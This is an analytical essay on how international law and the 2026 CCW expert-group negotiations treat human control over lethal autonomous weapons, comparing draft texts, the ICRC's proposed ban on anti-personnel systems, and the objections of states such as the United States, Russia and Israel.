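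The 2023 draft articles contain a long list of provisions, and the verb in each determines whether it is compulsory. Commanders "must" intend to strike military objectives or to deny the enemy access to specific locations that are military objectives. The weapon "needs to perform with adequate reliability". Under the draft, states only "should" provide understandable interfaces and train their personnel, and feasible precautions "may include" monitoring the weapon. Commanders may also rely on the weapon to identify and select targets if they act in good faith and with due diligence. Whether this reliance is lawful may depend on the weapon's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. This is an obligation of conduct, and an investigator would have to establish what the commander knew at the time.

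The article on proportionality also has a gap. It forbids a commander to use the weapon when "the commander has assessed" that the civilian harm will be excessive. A commander who never made an assessment would not violate that sentence, but could still violate the existing rules on precautions and proportionality.

Under Article 7, the draft articles neither create legal obligations nor permit departures from existing ones, so nobody could violate the articles themselves. In its own submission to the UN, the United States said that states should set out specifically how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how armies can implement it. Non-binding articles like these can still influence how courts and armies interpret the law, but a prosecutor would have to prove a violation of some other rule.

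How strongly a requirement is worded and whether the document containing it is legally binding are separate choices. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the expert group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". A requirement that uses "must" could therefore end up in a non-binding political declaration, and one that uses "should" could end up in a treaty.

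Process duties govern the testing, training and legal review that a state carries out before anyone launches a weapon. They bind ministries and developers more than the crew, and a state violates them by omitting a step or doing it badly. The two older CCW protocols already contain such duties. The protocol on blinding lasers includes training among the precautions armies must take, and the amended mines protocol requires operating procedures and training suited to each person's duties.

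Draft Protocol VI would require a new review when a modification, including one that results from machine learning, changes a weapon's effects or use. It would also require risk assessments and rules for registering and tracking autonomous weapons. Its compliance article follows the amended mines protocol almost word for word, but omits that protocol's duties to train troops and to provide criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of the rules. The American-backed draft articles include training and accountability for personnel, but only as things that states should do.

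Process duties are the easiest for a careful state to comply with because they depend on its own preparations, not on what happens in battle. This also makes them hard for outsiders to verify, since the state writes the test reports and decides who may read them. To address this, Draft Protocol VI requires annual compliance reports and transparency about all aspects of development, but a state's own report is weak evidence that its tests were good.

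### A ban on weapons that target people

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC drafted treaty wording for its two limits on targets. The first would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The second would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those with target profiles that represent people in some other way.

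The ICRC's wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the amended mines protocol, but is broader. The protocol's definition covers only mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person is present or touches them, so a mine built mainly for vehicles can fall outside it even if a person could set it off. The ICRC omits "primarily" and covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. A crew would therefore violate the ban if they reprogrammed an anti-vehicle munition to attack people.

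The ban would not protect a tank's crew from a munition that recognises tanks, because the munition's profile represents the vehicle. Motorcycles are a harder case, since the profile of a motorcycle with someone on it may partly represent a person. Drafters would have to decide whether the ban covers such profiles.

A ban on weapons that use sensors to select people as targets would require human control over attacks on people, even if the law didn't use the term "human control". An army could still attack enemy soldiers with a guided munition if an operator selected them. The ban would be stricter than a general duty of human control, which might only require an operator to supervise the weapon and be able to veto an attack.

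The ICRC argues for the ban partly because civilians and people who are wounded or surrendering are difficult to recognise. A weapon that keeps attacking people who have surrendered may also violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Opponents could answer that some trenches contain only enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets. Even there, the software would have to recognise a soldier who surrenders seconds before the strike.

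The ICRC also gives reasons that do not depend on how well the software works. Police forces might acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain them, and more accurate recognition could make the weapons more attractive to a group that wants to kill particular people. This risk of proliferation supports a ban on developing and producing the weapons more directly than it supports a duty to supervise them, because such groups are unlikely to follow rules on supervision.

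An investigator might find the ban harder to apply than a ban on mines. The investigator can examine the mechanism of a pressure-sensitive mine, but a weapon that targets vehicles may differ from one that targets people only in a software file that the crew can replace. Footage of a strike may also look the same whether an operator or the sensor selected the person. Proof would probably require both the software and the record of the operator's commands.

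The rule limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature addresses the risk that a target, such as a bus that briefly carried troops, may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It would also prevent armies from using autonomous weapons against bridges, requisitioned lorries and buildings with snipers inside, even if a person had checked the target shortly before launch.

The ICRC sees a recent trend towards looser limits on where and against what targets armies may use autonomous weapons, so current practice may not last without a rule. Earlier drafts by the expert group's chair restricted targets to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft did not. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, again called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

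### Combining a ban with regulation

Under the two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers already has this structure. Article 1 prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Article 2 requires armies to take all feasible precautions against causing such blindness when using other lasers, which remain legal.

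The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), a study of European positions, reports that Germany and France have promoted the two-tier approach since 2021. France would prohibit lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate "partially autonomous" lethal weapons through measures across their life cycle. Germany wants people to retain control at all times over every system that remains legal, through "control in design" and "control in use". The French position leaves more room for a person to exercise control while programming the weapon and setting the limits of its mission.

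In 2025, Germany, France and nine other European states submitted a working paper on the "human element", a broader term than control. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists a 2025 version of the American-backed draft articles, which Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined as sponsors. No state sponsored both documents, which suggests a division among European members of NATO, but the division is not clear-cut. The Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden all sponsored the paper on the human element, yet the Lieber Institute notes that the Netherlands and various Nordic countries also prefer a flexible approach based on context.

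A two-tier treaty needs a definition that covers both the prohibited and the regulated weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that France and several other delegations wanted to keep the expert group's definition broad and stressed that a weapon is not prohibited merely because it falls within the definition. A broad definition would bring a Phalanx under the rules on use, while one that covered only weapons outside human control might leave it unregulated.

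Europe already has one binding requirement in the form of a funding condition. The Lieber Institute reports that the European Defence Fund, which finances military research and development, pays only for projects that keep meaningful human control over lethal decisions. This condition can influence a weapon's design years before an army buys it, but it binds only those who receive the money, not companies funded elsewhere or commanders who later use the weapon.

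### One munition under five rules

A hypothetical munition shows how far these forms diverge. It circles for up to an hour, looking for mobile missile launchers with a camera. An operator can watch the video and abort a strike while the data link works. If the link fails, the munition goes on searching. Suppose that it is subject to five separate rules:

- The general duty requires operators to be able to supervise the weapon effectively and abort its attacks throughout its use.
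- The ban on uncontrollable weapons covers those whose effects nobody can control in any circumstances.
- The list of limits requires the crew to set a search area, and the munition to deactivate itself within five minutes of losing its link.
- The process duty requires the army to test the weapon in the conditions where it plans to use it, and to train the crew.
- The anti-personnel ban follows the ICRC's wording.

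The table shows which rules the army violates in four situations. It has completed the required tests and training in all but the first.

| Situation | General duty | Ban on uncontrollable weapons | List of limits | Process duty | Anti-personnel ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army plans to use the munition in snow but tests it only in summer, and has not yet launched it | Probably not | No | No | Yes | No |
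| Jamming cuts the link after 10 minutes; after 40 minutes the munition destroys a launcher in an empty forest | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| The link works, but the munition mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher; the operator has six seconds to react and does not abort, and the driver dies | Disputable | No | No | No | No |
| The crew load a profile for people, and the munition finds and kills enemy soldiers in an open field while an operator watches | Probably not | No | No | No | Yes |

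The ban on uncontrollable weapons makes no difference in any of these situations, because the army can control the munition's effects in at least some places. The army violates two rules in the forest, although no civilian is harmed there, but it may have violated none when the driver dies. Limits and procedures lower the risk over many attacks, but an attack can still go wrong when a state complies with them.

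The proposals differ most over the strike in the forest. Under Draft Protocol VI, the loss of the abort function is probably a violation, at least if the army knew that the link might fail and had no other way to deactivate the munition. Under the 2023 draft articles, the crew could defend the strike by showing that they had good reason to trust the munition's software and believe the forest was empty. The ICRC's two rules on targets would not prevent this strike either, since a missile launcher is a military objective by nature, but they would prevent the attack on the soldiers, which both state proposals might allow.

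The crane lorry is the hardest case to cover. The strike does not clearly violate the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature, because the crew sent the munition to look for launchers and the software made a mistake. Whether it breached the general duty depends on whether six seconds allowed *effective* supervision. An exercise with planted false targets could provide evidence. If trained operators given six seconds stop only three out of 20 mistaken attacks, the abort button gives them little control. For that finding to establish a violation, a treaty would have to require that operators have enough time and information to notice a mistake. Its drafters would have to decide whether to specify how much is enough or leave that to each army.

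## What did states agree on human judgement and control in September 2026?

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements are not binding, but states could use them to draft a treaty, a political declaration or some other document. They include a requirement of "control and human judgment" and measures to implement it, but they lack some safeguards that earlier drafts contained.

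The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In the CCW, consensus means only that no party objects. Parties can still read the text differently, and in the final week their delegates explained its main terms in incompatible ways.

### Two years of drafts

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced the rolling text in 2024. The main later versions date from May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. On 7 July 2026 the chair circulated the June version as part of a draft final report, and on 11 August he offered alternative wording for much of it. He issued a revised report on the morning of 3 September, which left less than two days to settle the remaining disagreements. On the evening of Friday 4 September he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic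 practice that lets talks continue past a deadline, and the group then adopted its report.

The fullest record of these last days is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. The transcripts are sometimes garbled. For example, the software usually writes the abbreviation LAWS as "laws" and often drops the letter of a subparagraph.

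Paragraph numbers changed with almost every version, so commentary on the drafts is easy to misread. The measures for human control were in paragraph 36 of the July draft, paragraph 38 of the August suggestions and paragraph 37 of the 3 September revision. In the automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate refers to one of these measures as paragraph 36(d), so they seem to have returned to their July number.

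### Does "human" apply to control as well as judgement?

Reaching Critical Will reported that the May 2025 version of the rolling text contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law.

In August 2026 the chair reversed the order of the nouns, to "control and human judgment". Grammatically, "human" now applies only to judgement, whereas in the older phrase it applied to both nouns. Delegates debated the change on 1 September, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Israel supported it because the older phrase could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that "human mechanisms of control" are only one part of what may be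 needed to comply with IHL.

Pakistan objected that the new word order invites the idea that a machine could control itself. People set the search area, the target profile and the weapon's maximum flight time, so both these controls and the judgement behind them are human. Norway called the reversal a major concession but would accept it if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance. On the same day, a Human Rights Watch delegate asked states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

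The reversal matters less if the text also specifies that people exercise the control. The next sentence of the chair's August wording did so, and that sentence caused a more important dispute. Under it, human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with IHL.

Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation is enough. Its delegate said that this is sometimes true, but that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires constant care, which can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan focused on the word "provided". Under that wording, a commander who concluded in good faith that an attack would be lawful could satisfy the paragraph without having any means of limiting what the weapon did next.

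In the earlier example of the launcher in the city, the commander judged at 15:00 that a strike would be lawful, but by 15:40 the launcher was in a crowded street. On Pakistan's reading of the August sentence, the commander could satisfy it at 15:00 even if nobody could recall the munition.

Israel raised the opposite objection to the same sentence, that it could require a person to make a determination for each use of a weapon, which in Israel's view IHL does not demand. Israel proposed requiring only that the use comply with IHL, however a state achieves this. That wording would not separately require a human decision.

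Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and that it seemed to demand constant human control. Norway, which supported a version of the Irish proposal, replied that it would require much less than constant control. If the law demands a new judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

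Norway's reply answers the objection about missile defence fairly well, since nobody can make a fresh proportionality assessment in two seconds and the law requires only what is feasible. It works less well for a munition that has lost the link to its operator and searches for a long time, because circumstances may change enough to call for a new judgement that nobody could act on.

Almost all these delegations accepted indirect control in some form. The ICRC told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Pakistan thought its position was closer to that of the United States than it appeared, because the American delegation had also proposed that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control. Pakistan saw the remaining difference as one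 between care and capacity. A commander can take care in using a weapon that nobody can stop, but capacity requires that someone have the power to act.

The chair moved these paragraphs to informal talks on the evening of 3 September. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told the Review Conference's preparatory committee a week after the adoption that the adopted elements include a requirement of control and human judgement and a description of how people exercise it. Türkiye had already recorded its understanding that the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control.

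### What became of "context-appropriate"

In August the chair moved context into its own paragraph. Judging by delegates' proposed amendments, this paragraph listed the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the whole weapon system as factors to consider. States had endorsed the same factors in guiding principle (c) in 2019.

The adjective "context-appropriate" set a standard, however vague, because it implied that the amount of control had to suit the situation. A list of factors sets out what commanders should consider but doesn't require that the control they choose be sufficient. Israel wanted to add measures taken before use to the list, and was open to an American proposal that people should consider the factors in good faith, using information reasonably available at the time. That would protect commanders from criticism in hindsight, as IHL generally does,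 but would also make the paragraph more clearly a rule about conduct.

The chair's 3 September revision kept a paragraph on context. It also changed which law weapons must comply with. Earlier wording referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL", while the chair's summary of the adopted elements refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had said that the two mean much the same, since human rights law can also apply in armed conflict. The difference matters more to those who worry about police using autonomous weapons outside war.

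### The measures for exercising control

The December draft listed five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. The chair removed one by July and changed others in August and September. The table tracks the five measures and two related provisions.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with legal assessment by a human | Included | Included | Divided into two subparagraphs on 3 September |
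| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Included | Included in the August suggestions |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Included | Dropped from the August suggestions |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Only a human can change them | "Material" becomes the threshold |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-acting mechanism, or both | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | Included in the August suggestions |
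| Restriction to military objects | Included | Removed | The ICRC asks for its return |
| Refraining from manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Included | Included | Deleted on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Included | Still present on 3 September, with clarifications |

The August wording omitted the limit on engagements because "scale of operation" could be taken to cover it. Norway, Nigeria, the ICRC and others asked for the limit to be restored. Norway's delegate called it a very practical tool, because a weapon that has made its permitted number of strikes needs a new human authorisation before it continues. The limit also stops one repeated error from causing a long series of strikes, as in the earlier example of the snow-covered vehicles.

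According to the automatic United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair described one of the measures, apparently this one, as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report, with some clarification. That report called for limits on targets, duration and scope, so the measure probably still includes the general limits but not the separate reference to engagements.

The measure on mission parameters prevents a weapon from changing them on its own. In December the chair's wording covered significant changes by the system without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The August version required a human to carry out or authorise a change. If a crew confined a munition to an area of 10 square kilometres, for example, the munition could change course within that area to avoid a storm, but a person would have to approve extending the area to 15 square kilometres.

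Israel wanted to prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL, because a system may lawfully update itself within limits that people set beforehand. This argument has some merit, since a munition that narrows its own search when it detects a crowd makes civilians safer. But its crew could authorise that response before launch, and then the August wording would also allow it. Israel's amendment would also have left the measure with very little effect, since violations of IHL are already unlawful. The chair kept the measure on 3 September and made "material" the threshold for changes, a term that the United Kingdom had recommended for legal reviews because reviewers already know it. States could still disagree over whether an extra half square kilometre is material.

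The December wording on deactivation is less strict than the abort function in Draft Protocol VI. It joins timely deactivation and automatic mechanisms with "and/or", so either is enough. A loitering munition without a data link could comply by destroying itself after 20 minutes, even though nobody could stop it before then. The ICRC pointed out that the August suggestions require only that users be able to limit and deactivate the weapon, not that they do so in every attack.

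The restriction to military objects was ambiguous. The December draft confined the weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects", although Additional Protocol I uses the term "military objectives". The ICRC interprets "military objects" as objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and traces the restriction back to the May 2025 draft. But the phrase could also cover any object that the law already allows an army to attack, including a civilian lorry carrying soldiers. Removing the restriction changed little on this broader reading, but on the ICRC's reading it took away one of the few limits that clearly went beyond existing law.

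Delegations did not agree on whether a state must apply all the listed measures. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though their details would vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel proposed wording that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. Bangladesh complained that such language turns essential safeguards into options.

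The chair's August introduction to the list did not settle whether the measures were mandatory. Norway's delegate called it "quite clever" because it made them neither mandatory nor optional, and Pakistan accepted it as the best available outcome if a mandatory list was impossible. Such wording helps states reach consensus but gives commanders little guidance. An army might fit its munitions with a self-destruct timer, set no limit on their search area and consider its control adequate. The ICRC could object that a required measure was missing, while Canada or Israel could answer that the list had never required every measure.

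### "Shall", "must" and "should"

In the December draft, only the paragraph on manufacture and transfer used "shall". Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. States could keep the minimum number necessary for training and for developing countermeasures, but then had to destroy them. The other prohibitions concerned only the use of weapons and attacks on civilians.

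By the final week this was paragraph 34. Australia could accept it, on the understanding that any later negotiation would work out the exceptions. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to resemble the bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which apply "under any circumstances", or to create a new standard. If it was a new standard, Ukraine wanted to know its scope and limits.

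The chair deleted the paragraph the next morning. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implies treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already have. The subject could return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted to other users.

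The deleted provision could have affected human control early, while engineers can still change a weapon's design and before another army or an armed group owns it. The weapons review under Additional Protocol I does not replace it, because the review does not amount to a general ban on making or exporting such weapons.

The choice of verb shows what kind of provision the drafters thought they were writing. In treaties, "shall" usually creates an obligation and "should" recommends something, but "must" has no equally fixed role. Türkiye understood "must" in this text to refer to obligations that states already have under other law. On 3 September, the United States made a related demand that the text state existing legal principles accurately and distinguish them from everything else.

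On this approach, a provision can use "must" without adding a duty. Its effect also varies between states, because some are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Türkiye named six paragraphs that used "must", including the one on legal reviews. The wording in December was only that states "should" conduct these reviews, so "must" is firmer. But the chair also amended the paragraph on 3 September to allow for differences in national obligations, and a state outside the Protocol can argue that "must" does not bind it to Article 36.

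Ukraine tried to apply "must" to the paragraphs on bias in data and automation bias. Its delegate argued that preventing bias is part of taking precautions in attack, which is a duty. The argument is reasonable for a bias that a commander knows about and could feasibly correct. A general duty to remove bias from training data years before a war is harder to derive from existing law.

For human control, the drafters chose the word "needed", which is neither a command nor a recommendation. If an army must comply with IHL and human control is necessary for compliance, the army must provide that control. But a state can accept this reasoning and still argue that a particular weapon complies with IHL with very little human involvement. How much control is needed therefore depends on what existing law requires, and the expert group had not reached agreement on that.

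The drafters also weakened a provision on understanding the weapons. Under the December text, states should ensure that the weapons' capabilities and limitations "are understood", through realistic testing and the training of operators and commanders. The 3 September revision required only that they *can* be understood. The chair argued that nobody can guarantee what another person understands. That is true, but a state can test operators before it lets them use a weapon. Under the revised wording, an army might claim to comply by producing a clear manual, without checking whether operators had learned anything from it.

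Other changes strengthened the text. The July draft said that weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, none of which the December draft had mentioned. The United Kingdom preferred "explainable" without "traceable", because engineers use traceability to mean reconstructing a system's data and decisions, not finding the person responsible. Australia and Singapore wanted to qualify the terms with words such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". On 3 September the chair kept the provision but added clarifications, because some states did not regard the terms as agreed terms of IHL.

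### Which weapons the control provisions cover

These provisions apply only to weapons that fit the characterisation in paragraph 25. The adopted text covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". The earlier version quoted in Sari (2026) did not mention loss of life in its main sentence.

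The new words could be read to exclude any weapon designed to destroy equipment, but the chair ruled out this reading on 4 September, before the group adopted the report. According to the automatic transcript, the chair stated that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, including how it attacks, and not on its main function or the purpose for which engineers designed it. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function.

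A Harpy is therefore covered even if its crew aim only to destroy radars, because its warhead can kill people beside them. A Phalanx in automatic mode is probably covered too, since it could shoot down a crewed aircraft. A drone that catches other drones in a net may not be covered if neither the net nor the falling drone is likely to kill anyone. It is less clear whether weapons that can injure but are unlikely to kill are covered. The December draft specified that a system was not excluded just because it was used only to injure people or damage objects.

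Targeting aids such as Gospel and Lavender remain outside the characterisation, so the control provisions do not address hurried approvals of the kind alleged in Gaza. The ordinary rules on attacks still apply to strikes approved this way.

The most important exclusion is for weapons that attack targets people have already chosen, including a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this phrase means a grouping that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. The characterisation still covers a weapon if personnel give it a category of target, such as a model of tank, and the weapon itself determines which objects to attack. The American directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in almost the same way.

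This line is clear in extreme cases. A munition sent after any lorry of a certain type is covered, but one sent after a single lorry that an operator has marked on a screen is not. The line is less clear when a commander knows from intercepted radio messages that an enemy company with 12 tanks is hiding in a forest, but not where any of the tanks are. The commander has identified a particular formation, but the munition still has to determine which objects in the forest belong to it. If another unit's ambulances are parked under the same trees, the risk of a mistake is much the same as in a search for a category of target.

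The chair's statement favours excluding the attack on the company, because the personnel identified the formation. But the statement could also be read as covering the attack, because the system determines which objects to attack within an area. The chair told delegates to read the two sentences together and consistently, which does not settle how precisely a commander must know the group. A state that wanted to avoid the control provisions could describe its targets as formations wherever possible.

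The exclusion is also difficult to combine with the capability test. A munition that can search for tanks by itself has the same capability whether its crew send it to attack a category of target or one particular formation. If capability alone determines whether it is a lethal autonomous weapon system, it is one in both attacks. But the control provisions may apply to one mission and not the next if the classification depends on how targets are selected. Duties about design and testing make little sense if they change between missions, so negotiators would have to specify whether the exclusion applies to a type of weapon or to a particular use of it.

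Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, makes a different criticism, of the words "operating together", in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The June 2026 draft had referred to "functionally integrated technological components", which suggested that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. For example, a weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it.

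The chair held that the new words mean the same and merely avoid a term that delegations understood in different ways. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a possible target, software elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination forms the weapon system. Sari adds that the test is capability, so components might fall within the characterisation simply because they could contribute to an attack. Article 36 might then require states to review assets that are not weapons.

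The point about individual components depends on a rather broad reading. Grammatically, the combination has to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, so a camera or a weather station would not be an autonomous weapon by itself. But Sari is right that it matters for human control which components the combination includes. If it includes the software that confirms targets, developers may have to make that software predictable and test it together with the weapon. They could leave that software out of these requirements if the combination is only the munition and its launcher, even though a mistake is most likely to begin there.

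The more kinds of system a characterisation covers, from ship defences to networks of sensors, the harder it is to require the same measures for all of them. Delegations that wanted flexible measures could point to this variety. A narrower characterisation might have made it easier to agree on stricter measures, but those measures would have applied to fewer weapons.

### A basis for negotiations, or a diluted text?

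On 3 September, Switzerland described the revised report as the minimum basis on which states could move forward. Its delegate proposed judging the text by whether it was legally sound, preserved the two-tier approach, and was robust enough for the next phase of work. The United States applied the same tests and thought the text did well except in its statement of the law. Canada and Brazil described it as a text on which states could compromise, and South Korea was generally ready to accept it as it stood.

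Austria was more critical a week later. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations, that important paragraphs had disappeared, and that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Austria still called the agreed elements a solid basis and wanted states to use them to negotiate a protocol.

Human Rights Watch also lowered its demands. On 1 September its delegate urged states to adopt the July draft or something stronger, and warned that "anything less" would undo their progress. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. This judgement may be as much tactical as legal, since an organisation that wants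 a treaty has little reason to reject elements that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted.

Support for the earlier drafts does not show support for everything in the final one. In September 2025, 42 states declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By the morning of 4 September 2026, when the group had not yet adopted its report, more than 70 states supported the group's work on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC called the elements a "strong and sufficient basis", but it was referring to the July draft and still wanted additions.

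The text is most convincing as a basis for negotiation where it is specific. It characterises weapons by their capability, lists practical measures, and records agreement that people can exercise control indirectly. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 would have been a much harder starting point, because they left the necessary measures almost entirely open. The critics have a stronger case on the content of a future duty, because several compromises work only as long as nobody has to apply them. An investigator, for example, would need to know whether the measures are compulsory and whether a commander must be able to act on a new judgement after launch.

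The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. States can therefore still seek stricter control by proposing the deleted provisions again, or looser control by challenging those that remain.

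## Why do some states reject a binding duty of meaningful human control?

Hours before the expert group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026, diplomats still doubted that it would because of American and Russian opposition, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Both governments then joined the consensus, probably in part because the elements are not legally binding. The day before the adoption, France had told the group that "this text is not a treaty", according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

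A government can object to what a duty of human control would require, to making it legally binding, or to both. Drafters can address the first objection with better wording, but no wording will satisfy a government that does not want a treaty. The table separates these objections for the six military powers that have resisted most.

| State | Content of a duty | Binding form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects the term "human control" and proposes "good faith human judgement and care" | Prefers voluntary norms |
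| Russia | Accepts human control in principle, but would leave its forms and methods to each state | Opposes a new treaty |
| India | Wants to cover only "lethal" systems | Has long called a treaty premature |
| Israel | Wants to require compliance with IHL, however a state achieves it | Opposes a new treaty |
| Türkiye | Accepts "control and human judgment" if it adds nothing to existing law | Opposes a new treaty |
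| China | Would ban a narrowly defined class of weapons | Open to a treaty on that class |

### Is existing law enough?

*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough. IHL regulates what attackers do to people and objects, whatever weapon they use, and it applied to guided missiles and armed drones without a new treaty for either. States gain nothing from a new duty that only repeats the old rules, and one that departs from them would make commanders apply two overlapping standards to the same attack. A special rule for autonomous weapons could also weaken the general rules, because a lawyer might argue that states would not have written it unless the general rules had left a gap.

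The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on American policy, describes the American argument that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that responsibility stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve a weapon. Russia also relied on existing law at the Review Conference in November, according to the legal news site Jurist. It cited its own 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and keep to consensus.

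The American argument that IHL already requires human judgement in every attack is hard to reconcile with strong opposition to a treaty. Writing that requirement down would place little extra burden on a law-abiding army. If the burden would be large, the law presumably requires less than the United States claims. The United States could answer that IHL requires judgement but leaves its timing and manner to the commander, which is probably the most accurate reading of the existing rules. On that reading, however, the rules do not specify how long before a munition strikes the judgement may be made, and supporters of a new duty want to settle that question.

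Pakistan told the expert group in March 2026 that states should ask whether its safeguards can meet this century's challenges, not whether the words already appear in IHL. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) also reports the ICRC's view that the text should not only restate the law but also clarify how existing rules apply and add specific measures. States did this in 1995, when they adopted the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. The law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether that covered deliberate blinding, and the protocol settled the question for its parties.

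The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, mentioned accountability as another reply to opponents of a binding duty. IHL places obligations on states and people, not on machines. If a commander has good reason to launch a well-tested munition and it hits a school bus, the commander may have violated no rule. Opponents can answer that the same is true when a fin jams on an ordinary missile. Autonomous weapons differ in degree, because they make more of the choices that can go wrong. A duty to set limits before launch would narrow the accountability gap, because a commander who set none would have violated a rule whatever the munition did.

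The objection that existing law is clear enough is broader than most, because if it were true, no new duty would be needed. It is a good argument against a treaty that merely required armies to comply with IHL, but not against one that settled a point on which states interpret IHL differently, such as human control.

### Control as a means to lawful effects

Israel wanted the elements to require only a lawful result because, in its view, the law protects civilians from unlawful attacks but does not prescribe how an attacker avoids them. Human control is one way to avoid such attacks, and a treaty that made it compulsory could rule out a better way.

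The United States developed this argument in two working papers in 2018. The first listed ways autonomy might reduce civilian harm, including munitions that destroy themselves if they find no target, software that alerts commanders to civilians nearby, and defences that reduce soldiers' need to return fire hastily. The second described how less human control can save a pilot's life, as when a system takes over a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The second paper also pointed out that operators who approve every recommended strike by reflex have control over the weapon but exercise hardly any judgement.

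In 2019, Russia suggested that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that results from an operator's mistakes, mental and physical state, or ethical and religious views. This is plausible for states such as fatigue and fear. But Russia also treated a soldier's ethical scruples as a source of harm, although a soldier who refuses to fire at a doubtful target may be the last protection for the people there.

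A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds if autonomous strikes wrongly hit civilians less often. In a hypothetical case where this happens in 4 of every 100 strikes approved by a person and 2 of every 100 autonomous strikes, the rule would cause two extra wrongful strikes per hundred. No army has published evidence of this kind for attacks on land, and experiments on human supervision have produced conflicting results.

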